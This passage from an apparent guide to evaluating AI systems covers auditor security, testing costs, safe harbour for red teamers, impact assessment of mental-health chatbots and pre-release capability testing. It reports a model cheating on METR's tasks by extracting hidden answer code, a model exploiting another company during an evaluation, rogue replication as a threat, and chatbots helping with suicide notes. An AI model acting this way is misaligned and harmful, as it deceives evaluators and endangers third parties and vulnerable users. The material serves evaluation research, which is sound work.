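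METR has since separated its public services from its internal systems, hired a security lead, and added spending alerts to keys where it can. The incidents fit three of Hurel and colleagues' categories: a compromised credential, accidental exposure, and access that outlasts its purpose, because the first attacker installed a key for returning later. A developer that checked only how an auditor handles model weights would have missed both problems, which suggests that the weakest point may be well away from the secret material.

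The auditor's test environment can also endanger people outside the audit. Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside testing company, had given a Meta model internet access during an evaluation. The model then exploited a security weakness at another company. None of the seven categories clearly covers this, since they mostly concern harm to the developer's model and secrets. An access agreement should specify who checks that a test is isolated and who has the authority to stop it.

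### What the testing costs

The cost of running a model depends heavily on the kind of test. Suppose a developer charges $10 per million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The ministry's auditors ask 3,000 questions about doses in each of two languages. If each exchange uses 1,000 tokens, the test uses 6 million tokens and costs $60 to run. If clinicians need three minutes to judge each answer, they will spend 300 hours judging them all, so nearly all the money goes to paying the clinicians.

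The balance can change with agents. An agent on a long task reads files, writes code and tries again after errors, so one attempt might use 5 million tokens. At the same price of $10 per million tokens, ten attempts at each of 200 tasks would cost $100,000. METR overlooked $600,000 of stolen use among its ordinary work, which gives some idea of the volumes involved.

Total budgets are larger, as Brundage and colleagues' estimates for the four assurance levels suggest. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR sought about $5 million for each of its three main areas of work in 2026. By August it had announced commitments of around $71 million over six months. Few auditors can expect to raise that much, and even METR receives access and tokens from AI companies it evaluates. Free tokens make larger tests possible, but the developer can stop supplying them, so an auditor should keep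 enough money of its own to repeat the most important tests.

### Testing without an invitation

Researchers who have no agreement with a developer can still study the public product. This takes less money and no confidentiality agreement, but it can breach the terms of service, which commonly forbid users from getting around safeguards, as red teamers do. The developer's automated systems may not distinguish a researcher from a criminal, and if the account is closed, the study ends. The developer could also sue for breach of contract or invoke laws against unauthorised computer access. Adan and colleagues count both lost access and legal threats among the obstacles evaluators face.

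In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers for two commitments: a legal safe harbour, under which the company would not sue good-faith researchers, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, because a suspended account can stop their testing even if the company has promised not to sue.

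It is difficult to decide which researchers are acting in good faith and should be protected. A developer that makes this decision itself can exclude its critics. But if anyone can claim the protection, so can someone who wants self-harm instructions for reasons other than research. An outside body such as a university could vouch for researchers, though this might leave out people without an institution. One company's promise also doesn't bind anyone else, so a researcher who extracts another person's private data from a chatbot may still face a claim from that person.

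A safe harbour also doesn't give researchers any more access. They still have only black-box access to a product that may change from day to day. Researchers without a safe harbour should read the terms before they start, ask for written permission if they can do so safely, avoid other people's data and save every answer with its date. These records will still be useful if they lose the account.

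### Who lacks the means

Money, computing power and invitations are concentrated in a few countries. Adan and colleagues examined twelve evaluation projects concerning African languages, users or institutions, from November 2022 to December 2025. They asked who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computers, data, funds and model access it used. African teams often supplied data, language skills and test tasks while institutions elsewhere controlled the infrastructure. Teams that designed an evaluation but did not control its infrastructure were at most partly independent.

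The kind of help an evaluation project needs depends on what it lacks. AfroBench, a test of language models in African languages, has been cited as an example of a project whose designers cannot run or sustain it without resources that others control. More computing power would help such a team, provided nobody could withdraw it. Lelapa AI, a South African company, designs and runs its own evaluations but has limited resources. Kenya's AI Safety Institute helped with a joint test that others led. Extra computers alone would not give it a say in how the results are scored.

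Access and costs are also unequal. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations figure that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing resources. People who work in languages with little digital text pay more for each useful answer. Because providers charge in US dollars, a fall in the local currency during a study can also push it over budget.

Poverty explains only part of the pattern. Adan and colleagues also recorded the roles of all ten member institutes, most of them from high-income countries, in three joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. The European Union's AI Office ran tests that others had designed, which is the reverse of AfroBench's position. This evidence comes from published documents on a small number of projects. Well-funded evaluators can also be dependent. Adan and colleagues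 treat credits from a provider as only partly under an evaluator's control, and by that rule METR's donated tokens are a weakness too.

If the health ministry shares an audit with other countries and only sends translators, it will have to ask the lead auditor for help each time the chatbot changes. It should instead reserve part of the budget for a local team with its own accounts, the right to publish and enough computing time to rerun the dose questions after every update.

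## Assessing effects on people and society

The health ministry's dose questions measure how often its chatbot gives a dangerous answer. The number of patients harmed also depends on what they do with the answers. Suppose one clinic uses a model that makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 1,000 answers, and its patients follow every answer. A neighbouring clinic uses a model that makes 5 such errors per 1,000 answers, but a pharmacist catches nine out of ten before anyone takes the medicine. Patients there act on an average of 0.5 errors per 1,000 answers, compared with 1 at the first clinic, so the model with the worse score does less harm. If the pharmacist leaves, that model does more harm than the other, although neither model has changed.

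A sociotechnical impact assessment studies a model together with the setting in which it is used. The effects of a chatbot that teenagers confide in are harder to recognise as harmful than a wrong drug dose, because similar conversations may comfort one user and isolate another.

### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides safety evaluation into three layers, each adding context. The capability layer covers the system and its parts, including the model's outputs, the training data and the filters. The human interaction layer covers whether the system works for the people who use it and whether using it has side effects, such as excessive trust. The systemic impact layer covers effects on institutions, the economy, society and the natural environment.

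Their main example is misinformation. A test of factual accuracy measures how often a model produces false statements. Whether readers believe a false statement depends on who they are, why they are using the product and whether it labels AI-generated material. Whether the public loses trust in the news also depends on social norms and on institutions such as fact-checkers. A developer could halve its model's error rate and still leave people worse informed if they stopped checking the answers as a result.

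Assessors can work on all three layers at once. Economists, for instance, can study the effects of a comparable technology before a product exists. Weidinger and colleagues, who all worked at Google DeepMind, assign the main responsibility for the capability layer to model developers and for human interaction to application developers. They consider governments and other outside groups often best placed to study systemic effects. But these groups rarely hold the usage data. For this work, an assessor may need anonymised logs and permission to survey users more than access to a model's weights.

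Weidinger and colleagues reviewed existing evaluations in October 2023 and found that most measured capability and 75% covered text. Few examined users or wider social effects.

### Two lists of possible effects

Assessors also need a way to avoid overlooking whole kinds of harm. Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, drew up two lists after workshops with experts from industry, academia, civil society and government. One list covers what people can evaluate in a base system, meaning a model and its components before anyone has chosen an application. It has seven categories:

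- bias, stereotypes and representational harms, such as linking a group with demeaning traits
- cultural values and sensitive content, including hate speech and material that is offensive in some cultures
- disparate performance, where the system works less well for some groups
- environmental costs and carbon emissions
- privacy and data protection, including leaks of personal information from training data
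- financial costs of training, running and maintaining the system
- data and content moderation labour, meaning the pay and conditions of people who label data or screen disturbing material

The other list covers effects that depend on how people and institutions use the system.

| People-and-society category | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Trustworthiness and autonomy | Whether people still trust the news and other information; overreliance on what a system produces; loss of privacy and its effect on a person's sense of self |
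| Inequality, marginalisation and violence | Erasure of communities; long-term marginalisation; abusive or violent content |
| Concentration of authority | Military use, surveillance and weapons; the imposition of norms and values |
| Labour and creativity | Intellectual property; jobs and the economy |
| Ecosystem and environment | Widening gaps in resources; environmental impacts |

Emotional reliance on a chatbot fits best under overreliance, where Solaiman and colleagues note that conversational interfaces can elicit trust and strong emotions, which someone could abuse to manipulate users. None of the seven base categories covers emotional reliance directly, so an assessor who used only those could miss it. The lists also don't rank their entries, so an assessor who writes one paragraph per category will give the same attention to trivial and fatal harms.

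### From the setting to a chain of causes

Suppose a school district wants to give 20,000 students aged 14 to 18 a general chatbot for homework, and expects that some will talk to it about their troubles. An assessment could follow seven steps:

1. Describe the setting.
2. Identify the people affected.
3. State each possible harm as a chain of causes.
4. Choose an indicator for each link in the chain.
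5. Collect evidence.
6. Judge how severe the harm is and who bears it.
7. Decide on mitigation and set a date for review.

The product's description sets out the use that the district intends, so it is a poor guide to how students will use it. Interviews with students can reveal other uses, though students may not admit to the most private ones. Usage logs from a trial would show when students write and for how long, but not why. Field observation adds context, such as whether students share accounts, but people behave differently when somebody watches them. The assessors might combine logs from a short trial with confidential interviews and look for contradictions between the two.

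The people affected include parents, school counsellors, friends who hear less from a student and the workers who moderated the training data. Participatory workshops let these groups point out harms that the assessors hadn't considered. The workshops most often fail because confident people with free time attend and isolated students don't. Weidinger and colleagues add that taking part uses up people's time and can expose a community to unwanted surveillance.

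A human rights impact assessment bases the same step on the law. The assessors list the internationally recognised rights that the product may affect, here including the rights to life, health and privacy, and identify whose rights are at risk. This covers people a customer survey would miss, because people have these rights whether or not they use the product. The assessment fails if the assessors match each feature to a right without finding out how people are affected, or if the company chooses whom they consult.

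Assessors should describe the chain of causes specifically enough for evidence to contradict it. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot before her death, but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. One case can't establish that the chatbot caused the death, but it does show a link that assessors could easily omit, which is whether anybody else knows about the suicidal thoughts. They should also write down the favourable chain, in which a student who would have told nobody tells the chatbot, which persuades them to see a counsellor. Interviews and incident reports are good sources for both chains, but one vivid case can make an unusual chain look typical.

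### Choosing indicators

For the unfavourable chain, the district's assessors might choose these indicators:

| Link | Indicator | Method | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A distressed student writes to the chatbot | Share of students who seek emotional support from it | Anonymous survey, trial logs | Students hide private use |
| The chatbot misses the danger or helps with a harmful request | Rate of each harmful behaviour | Benchmark or simulated conversations | The test users don't resemble real students |
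| The student confides in the chatbot instead of a person | Change in contact with friends and family | Field study over several months | The students of most concern drop out |
| The student's condition worsens | Validated measures of well-being and loneliness | Randomised user experiment | The experiment is too short, or excludes vulnerable people for their safety |
| Fewer students reach professional help | Counselling visits compared with need | Comparison with schools that don't yet have the chatbot | Staffing or other changes explain the difference |

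An indicator needs construct validity, meaning it measures what the assessors say it measures. Weidinger and colleagues describe a test of harmful stereotyping that counted associations between pairs of words, including harmless ones such as "Norwegian" and "salmon". Solaiman and colleagues warn that stereotype tests may also flag neutral statements of fact, such as a high rate of lactose intolerance in some population. In both cases, a model's bias score could rise without any increase in harm.

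Companies already record how long people spend with a chatbot, but time alone does not show whether they depend on it. A student may spend two hours a night studying chemistry with a chatbot without being dependent on it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomised study, argues that high usage alone cannot explain the effects on users. It treats loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence and problematic use as separate outcomes.

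Counting how often a chatbot mentions a crisis line has a similar weakness. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same answer. A model may urge a user to seek support and then help write the farewell note the user asked for. That answer passes if the indicator records only the crisis line, so assessors need to score each behaviour separately.

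### How chatbots answer people in crisis

The most extensive independent evidence on these answers comes from Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit, which published its mental health evaluation in August 2026. It tested 77 variants of models from eight developers, released between May 2024 and July 2026. It created 157 simulated users, many of them difficult cases, who showed signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania. These users held more than 50,000 multi-turn conversations with the models. Language models acting as graders, known as LLM judges, then scored the conversations for 14 behaviours.

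More than 30 clinical experts helped define and validate the behaviours. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other half are more exploratory. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real conversations, which Transluce used to make its simulated users more realistic.

The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for the older GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce found almost no cases of the newer models endorsing or facilitating suicide. Most of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. For example, recent models would still help with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that the story was about the user.

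The percentages describe a set of deliberately hard cases. They don't mean that a chatbot reinforces delusions in 36% of its conversations with the public, or even with people who have psychosis. The sample is also less varied than the number of conversations suggests. If Transluce spread them evenly, each variant held about 650 conversations, or roughly four with each simulated user. More conversations with the same 157 simulated users would give a better estimate for those users but add no new kinds of people.

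The comparison between old and new models is also limited because Transluce could access the older ones only through the developers' programming interface (API), and the consumer apps may have had extra safeguards at the time. Where it could compare current apps with the API, it found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners that pointed to sources of help. The school district should therefore not assume that an app will make up for a weak model.

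Other tests also suggest that chatbots struggle with indirect signs of distress. Arnaiz-Rodriguez (2026) found that models handled ambiguous signals poorly and relied on formulaic replies. Common Sense Media (2025), a group that assesses technology for children, observed that chatbots missed clear warning signs scattered through a conversation and lost track when other details came up. It added that good answers to explicit suicide prompts do not cover most mental health concerns. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) described research that found chatbots were good at recognising distress but often failed to direct users to help. The district needs to measure each ability separately, since a student may go without help if a chatbot fails at either.

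Single-question benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat, but they cannot detect warning signs that accumulate over ten messages. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) therefore built VERA-MH, a test of responses to suicidal thinking that simulates a conversation, judges it and rates the model. This is more realistic, but both the simulated user and the judge can be wrong, so assessors should have clinicians grade a sample of the same conversations. They should also publish the instructions, as *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) does for its simulated users and clinicians.

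The researcher Jared Moore told Tech Policy Press, in *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health*, that simulations were not enough, after a study in which models responded appropriately to suicidal thinking only 80% of the time. Moore began collecting real chat logs, which can show how a discussion changes over time. But the people who donate their logs may differ from other users, and nobody can rerun a real conversation with a different model, as Transluce can with a simulated one.

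The tests also concentrate on emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) makes this criticism and presents a benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that also covers conversations about matters such as everyday stress and difficult relationships. Once a test is public, developers can tune their models to it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Transluce published its simulated users and scoring rules so that others could check them, but developers can tune their models to these too. An assessor who reuses them should add new simulated users that no developer has seen.

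### What happens to the users

Transluce's simulated conversations belong to the capability layer, because a simulated student can't become lonelier, however realistic it is. Weidinger and colleagues say that evaluating human interaction requires human participants, and in 2023 they judged that simulating participants was not yet a mature enough method to support safety decisions.

User experiments give the best evidence of cause, because researchers decide who gets which chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), participants used an AI for a month. The researchers altered the model's internal calculations to increase or reduce its relationship-seeking behavior toward the user. The relationship-seeking versions raised people's mood by about 2.5 percentage points during a conversation, but the benefit shrank over repeated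 sessions. After a month, these versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. For emotional health, the estimated difference was zero, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a large average effect in either direction is unlikely.

The same experiment shows why duration is important. Participants who had emotional conversations with the AI ended the month in worse emotional health than those who talked about other things, but a single conversation had no such effect, so a one-day user test would have missed the difference. Even a month may be too short to detect changes in friendships. An average effect near zero may also hide benefits to some users and harm to others.

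Field studies can run for longer and follow people who chose to use the product. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service for talking with AI characters, and again about a year later. It found that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, through less interaction with other people. Only 439 users, or 37.1%, answered the second survey. The study would understate the harm if the loneliest users were less likely to reply, and overstate it if contented users were. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but any such correction depends on assumptions about the people who dropped out. Some users may also have turned to the chatbot because they were already withdrawing from their friends.

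Interviews can explain how reliance develops and what people get from it. Most participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults in romantic relationships with AI, reported benefits. One said that an AI companion's reminders had helped her take her medication much more consistently. Another relied less on medication for stress because of his companion, a change he may see as progress but a doctor may consider risky. People who are happy with such a relationship may also be more willing to discuss it with a researcher.

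*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) tries to distinguish ordinary reliance from harmful reliance. Among the behaviours it classed as emotional overreliance, seeing the AI as a genuine companion coincided with harm most often, 27 times. Some users became upset when the AI failed to give the care or understanding they expected from a companion. Assessors can use these counts to decide what to ask about, but cannot turn them into a rate for all users. The counts also do not establish whether the belief caused the distress or distressed people were more likely to form it.

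For the district, the evidence supports a trial of at least one school term with a comparison group. The assessors should follow up with students who stop answering and report results separately for those who were lonely at the start. They also need a counsellor on call, because it would be wrong to leave a deteriorating student without help just to keep the data complete.

### Effects beyond the individual user

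The systemic layer matters because so many people use these products. *Science & Tech Spotlight*, from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. An earlier RAND study, cited in MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026), put the share of young people at 13.1%. Of those users, 92.7% found the advice somewhat or very helpful. These surveys measure reach and satisfaction, but a user can be satisfied with advice that delays treatment.

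User studies can miss rare effects that still reach a great many people. If a chatbot seriously harms 1 in 10,000 users, a study of 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of including nobody it harmed. OpenAI says that more than one billion people use ChatGPT each week. Harm at the same rate would affect at least 100,000 of them.

A staged release is one way to look for wider effects. The district could introduce the chatbot in half its schools, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest after a term. If visits to counsellors fell by 15% in the schools with the chatbot, students might be coping better, or they might have stopped asking people for help. The assessors would need a survey of unmet need to tell these explanations apart. They should also record whether the district cuts counselling posts because it has a chatbot, a systemic effect that no test of the model could detect.

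### Judging severity and deciding what to change

Assessors must then decide which findings matter most. The United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) define severity by how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be remedied. Death is irreversible, so a small risk of it can matter more than a common annoyance. Cost-benefit calculations tend to go wrong at this step because modest benefits to thousands of students can outweigh a grave harm to three of them in the total. A benchmark average also hides harm to so few people. Assessors should therefore report who bears the harm before they calculate totals or averages.

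Measurements can't determine how much risk is acceptable. Weidinger and colleagues want thresholds to come from legitimate processes, such as expert groups, democratic institutions or deliberation that includes the people affected. A workshop with students, parents and clinicians could set the district's thresholds, as long as it meets before the results arrive.

Each mitigation should act on a particular link in the chain. The developer could train the model to recognise indirect signs of distress, the district could add a direct route to a counsellor, and both could withhold features that encourage students to treat the chatbot as a companion. But mitigations can have side effects. For example, an alarm could alert a counsellor when a student seems to be in crisis. If 40 of the 20,000 students are in crisis in a given week, and the alarm catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of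 the other students, it will identify 36 students in crisis and raise about 400 false alarms. Students who see classmates called in for no reason may take their troubles to a chatbot without an alarm. A small trial should test the alarm before the district relies on it.

Early assessments have the most influence, because the developer can still change the product easily, but they are based on the least evidence. Weidinger and colleagues call this tension Collingridge's dilemma. The district can reduce it by setting a review date and listing the events that would trigger an earlier review, such as a new model, a companion feature or the death of a student who used the service.

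### What developers and outsiders report

Developers' own reports contain little of the evidence on the base system that would save the district work. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, examined 186 reports that developers issued when they released models and 248 sources that appeared after release. Of those 248 sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 came entirely from developers, and 20 covered both a developer's own models and its competitors'.

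The researchers scored each source from 0 to 3 on Solaiman and colleagues' seven base categories. A source scored 0 if it reported no evaluation and 1 if it mentioned the subject only vaguely. It scored 2 if it gave concrete results, such as a benchmark score, but explained little of the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the evaluation and put it in context. For environmental and financial costs, the researchers adapted the rules to cover information about hardware and resource use. Two people independently scored a subset of 390 items to check how far they agreed.

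First-party reports scored 0.77 on average, and third-party evaluations scored 2.64. The gap appeared in all seven categories, but part of it probably comes from how the researchers gathered their sources. They searched for third-party studies on each subject, so the studies they found would normally contain an evaluation. They included developers' release reports regardless of content, and gave a report 0 on every subject it left out. The scores show where readers can find detailed evidence, but not that a typical outsider is more than three times as careful as a typical developer.

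Only 15 of the 186 first-party reports (8.06%) covered data and moderation labour. Third parties could hardly fill this gap, because only the developer knows how many people it employed to label data, where and on what terms. The same is true of energy use and financial costs, but outsiders can test a model for bias without asking the company.

Developers also came to report less on environmental costs and bias. The four sampled models from the third quarter of 2022 scored an average of 2.25 on environmental costs and 1.5 on bias. The 22 models from the second quarter of 2025 averaged 0.27 and 0.32. In the following quarter, the average score for bias rose to 1.09, while the one for environmental costs fell to 0.18. Quarterly averages partly reflect which companies released models, and some quarters include only one model. But reporting also declined within companies. Meta described its bias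 evaluations in detail for its early language models and mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release.

To find out why, Reuel and colleagues held ten interviews with people from for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025. One interviewee said that evaluations often ran only if they supported product adoption, affected business metrics or were required by regulation. The same person said that bias was not a priority and that the company played it down because of the political climate. Another interviewee called the environment "a touchy subject" on which companies preferred to report nothing. Some interviewees instead blamed a lack of good methods and staff. That explanation is plausible for privacy and moderation labour, but less so for environmental impacts, which developers used to report. The interviews suggest reasons for the pattern, but the sample was too small,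 and included too few people from outside Europe and North America, to show how common each reason is.

The study's main limitation is that it scored how detailed the reporting was, not how good the tests were. A developer that fully documented the test with "Norwegian" and "salmon" could earn a 3. The study also left out the people-and-society categories, so a developer could score 3 throughout without studying emotional reliance. The authors disclose that members of the coalition behind the study had contributed to some of the models and evaluations in it, and say they applied the same procedure to all of them.

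### Paperwork and the boundaries of harm

Critics can object that better scores would only produce longer documents. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that publicising gaps could encourage superficial compliance, and that new reporting duties could burden small developers and organisations in the Global South the most. A large company can pay somebody to fill in a template without changing how its product team works.

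Weidinger and colleagues reply that evaluations need real consequences, and that evaluators should be separate from the people who build the system. An outsider can check for consequences by asking which results would have delayed the launch, who had the power to delay it and what the company changed. If nobody can name a result that would have delayed the launch, the assessment was probably a formality. The burden on small organisations is a reason to share tests and to examine fewer harms, each in depth, starting with the most severe.

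Another objection is that assessors call anything they dislike a "harm". An adult may prefer an AI companion to a bad relationship, and most people interviewed in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* thought they had gained from their AI companions. Solaiman and colleagues limit social impact mainly to active, measurable, harmful effects. This helps to exclude speculation, but it also draws attention away from benefits. Assessors who count only harms will recommend against almost any product that people use when they are unhappy.

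It seems fairer to require evidence of a loss before calling reliance harmful. For the district's students, that could mean less contact with friends, failed attempts to cut down or worsening well-being compared with similar students who don't have the chatbot. The assessors should measure benefits just as carefully, including whether students who had told nobody about their troubles go on to see a counsellor. People will still disagree about how much solitude is bad for a teenager. The report can state the value judgement and who made it, so that parents and students can dispute it.

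However, Solaiman and colleagues hold that evaluations cannot justify applications that violate people's rights. If the district secretly passed students' confessions to the police, a reduction in average loneliness would not make that acceptable.

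## Testing a model before release

The school district can't estimate how many students a chatbot will harm without knowing how the chatbot behaves. The weeks before release are the last chance to find out without exposing any students. An outside team can't test everything in three weeks, so it should settle its plan before the developer opens the team's accounts.

### Planning and running a test

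A test starts from a specific account of what could go wrong. For example, "a person with little training uses the product to break into a small company's network" is specific enough for the team to know who is acting, what help that person needs and what success would look like, while "cyber risk" is too vague. The team should also write down which result would worry it.

The tasks should require the same abilities as the threat. For the network, they might include finding a way in, gaining wider permissions and reaching a protected file. The tasks also need to be hard enough to show the limits of the model's abilities. METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Anthropic's Mythos 5, but could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results. Harder tasks can be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the head of the testing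 company EquiStamp said that a more difficult cyber benchmark would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

The team then records the exact version of the model under test, along with its standing instructions, filters, tools and settings. A product name is not enough because it can cover several checkpoints, or saved states, of a model. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack on Cooling Tower, a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

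The next step is elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability. The team gives the model suitable tools, ample computing time and several attempts, and asks the developer to switch off refusals and filters because a refusal can look like inability. Several attempts are important because an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success.

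After measuring the model's ability, the team restores the safeguards and tests how the product behaves. To test a tendency, it might give an agent a task that the agent can't complete honestly and see whether the agent admits failure. To test a safeguard, red teamers might spend a fixed number of hours trying to extract forbidden help. The team should also include harmless requests, because a chatbot that refuses everything would pass a test with only harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model, working as an agent without its production safeguards, helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model tested and refused malicious requests least often.

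*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, urges companies to report results both before and after they add safeguards. Its worked example, on four models from 2024, used deliberately arbitrary thresholds of 60% accuracy on chemistry questions and 20% compliance with harmful requests. A model above the first threshold and below the second has the knowledge but usually refuses harmful requests, so an auditor should concentrate on how easily someone could get around its refusals.

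The team also needs something to compare a score with. It could give one group of novices the model and another only a search engine, then measure how much more the first group achieves. Comparing the model with an earlier one takes less work. For example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, to be similar in overall capabilities to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Experience with the older model can then help evaluators judge the newer one, but only if people use both with similar safeguards.

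The written conclusion should state the conditions under which it holds. In November 2025, METR called OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk incremental improvement with respect to two threats, the automation of AI research and "rogue replication", in which a model spreads copies of itself beyond human control. METR added that the model involved no changes critical to risk in what it could access, how OpenAI had designed it or what its training rewarded. Readers can therefore tell which later changes would require a new assessment.

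### METR on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR commonly measures a model's software ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR (2026) used this measure on GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final version and to a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails. It also provided the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. METR did not state how many days it had to test the model.

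METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon then depended on how METR counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
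| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as a success can overstate that ability. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considered none of the three resulting figures robust.

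It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This conclusion relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, so little of the evidence was independent of the company.

METR also found that the model did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI claims in its system card that the model did not reach even the lower "High" threshold. METR's finding is consistent with that claim but does not confirm it.

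The evaluation also had contractual limits. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, and the company could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### METR on Claude Opus 5.5

In September 2026, METR (2026) published a preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. METR assessed whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already dramatically accelerated that research while the company was developing the model. METR had API access for 10 business days and used five tasks. One was a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another tested conceptual reasoning with a set of rated arguments.

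Anthropic's system card describes external testing as consistent with the company's own conclusions that the model remained far from replacing its researchers and that internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. This is a modest claim, because five tasks can reveal a surprising jump in ability but provide little evidence of how fast a company worked over the preceding months. An outsider needs company records and interviews to assess that.

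METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, shows how much an outside test may depend on such information. METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran its own tests, again over 10 business days.

METR received no payment and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR did not try to verify that Opus 5.5 complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, or to establish whether the model had particular alignment properties, meaning whether it would act as its developers intend. The evaluation therefore gives limited evidence on one kind of risk, and would not help the school district decide whether the model is safe for a distressed student.

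### A government test of hacking ability

Governments also test models themselves. CAISI has agreements with AI companies that let it evaluate models before release, and AISI tests models before and after release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results from the hardest of a series of simulated networks that the institute built in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

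The Zero Energy network has stronger security than an earlier one, The Last Ones, which represented a small, weakly defended company. AISI did not deliberately plant a route for an attacker to succeed in Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both from OpenAI, broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Because all three models faced the same network, the results are good evidence that the two Astra models are more capable at this task than GPT-5.6 Sol.

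AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so a buyer would also want a separate test of how long the safeguards withstand a skilled attacker.

### How much a clean result proves

AISI's question had a clear answer because the models succeeded every time. A safety test more often looks for failures that are rare. Suppose the outside team sends the finished chatbot n independent requests and sees no harmful answers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

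(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np is about −ln(0.05), or 3.0. Dividing by n gives the limit of about 3/n, known as the rule of three.

A model that completes 3,000 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of 0.1%, or 10,000 failures in 10 million conversations of the same kind. The true number may be far lower, but 3,000 trials are too few to show that. The team would need 30,000 trials without a failure to lower the upper limit to 1,000 failures.

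Two assumptions often make the bound too low. The rule assumes that graders catch every failure. If people or an LLM judge miss one harmful answer in five, the bound after 3,000 trials with no recorded failures rises to 0.125%. The rule also assumes that trials are independent. If the team writes 100 requests and rewords each one 30 times, and the chatbot treats all versions of a request alike, there are only 100 independent trials and the bound is 3%. Guidance that CAISI lists as NIST AI 800-3 recommends that evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing their results, which would reveal any assumption of independence.

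Test requests are also not a random sample of use, because before release there is no public use to sample. Testers write what they can imagine, often in tidy sentences, and concentrate on dangerous subjects. Real users make typing errors, return to a subject after 50 messages and bring problems that nobody foresaw. If 1% of the 10 million conversations concern self-harm and the team tested only that subject, its 0.1% bound allows 100 failures among those 100,000 conversations and does not apply to the other 9.9 million.

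Malicious users keep trying to get past safeguards. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. The testing team should therefore report separate results for ordinary requests and persistent attacks.

### What can make a result wrong

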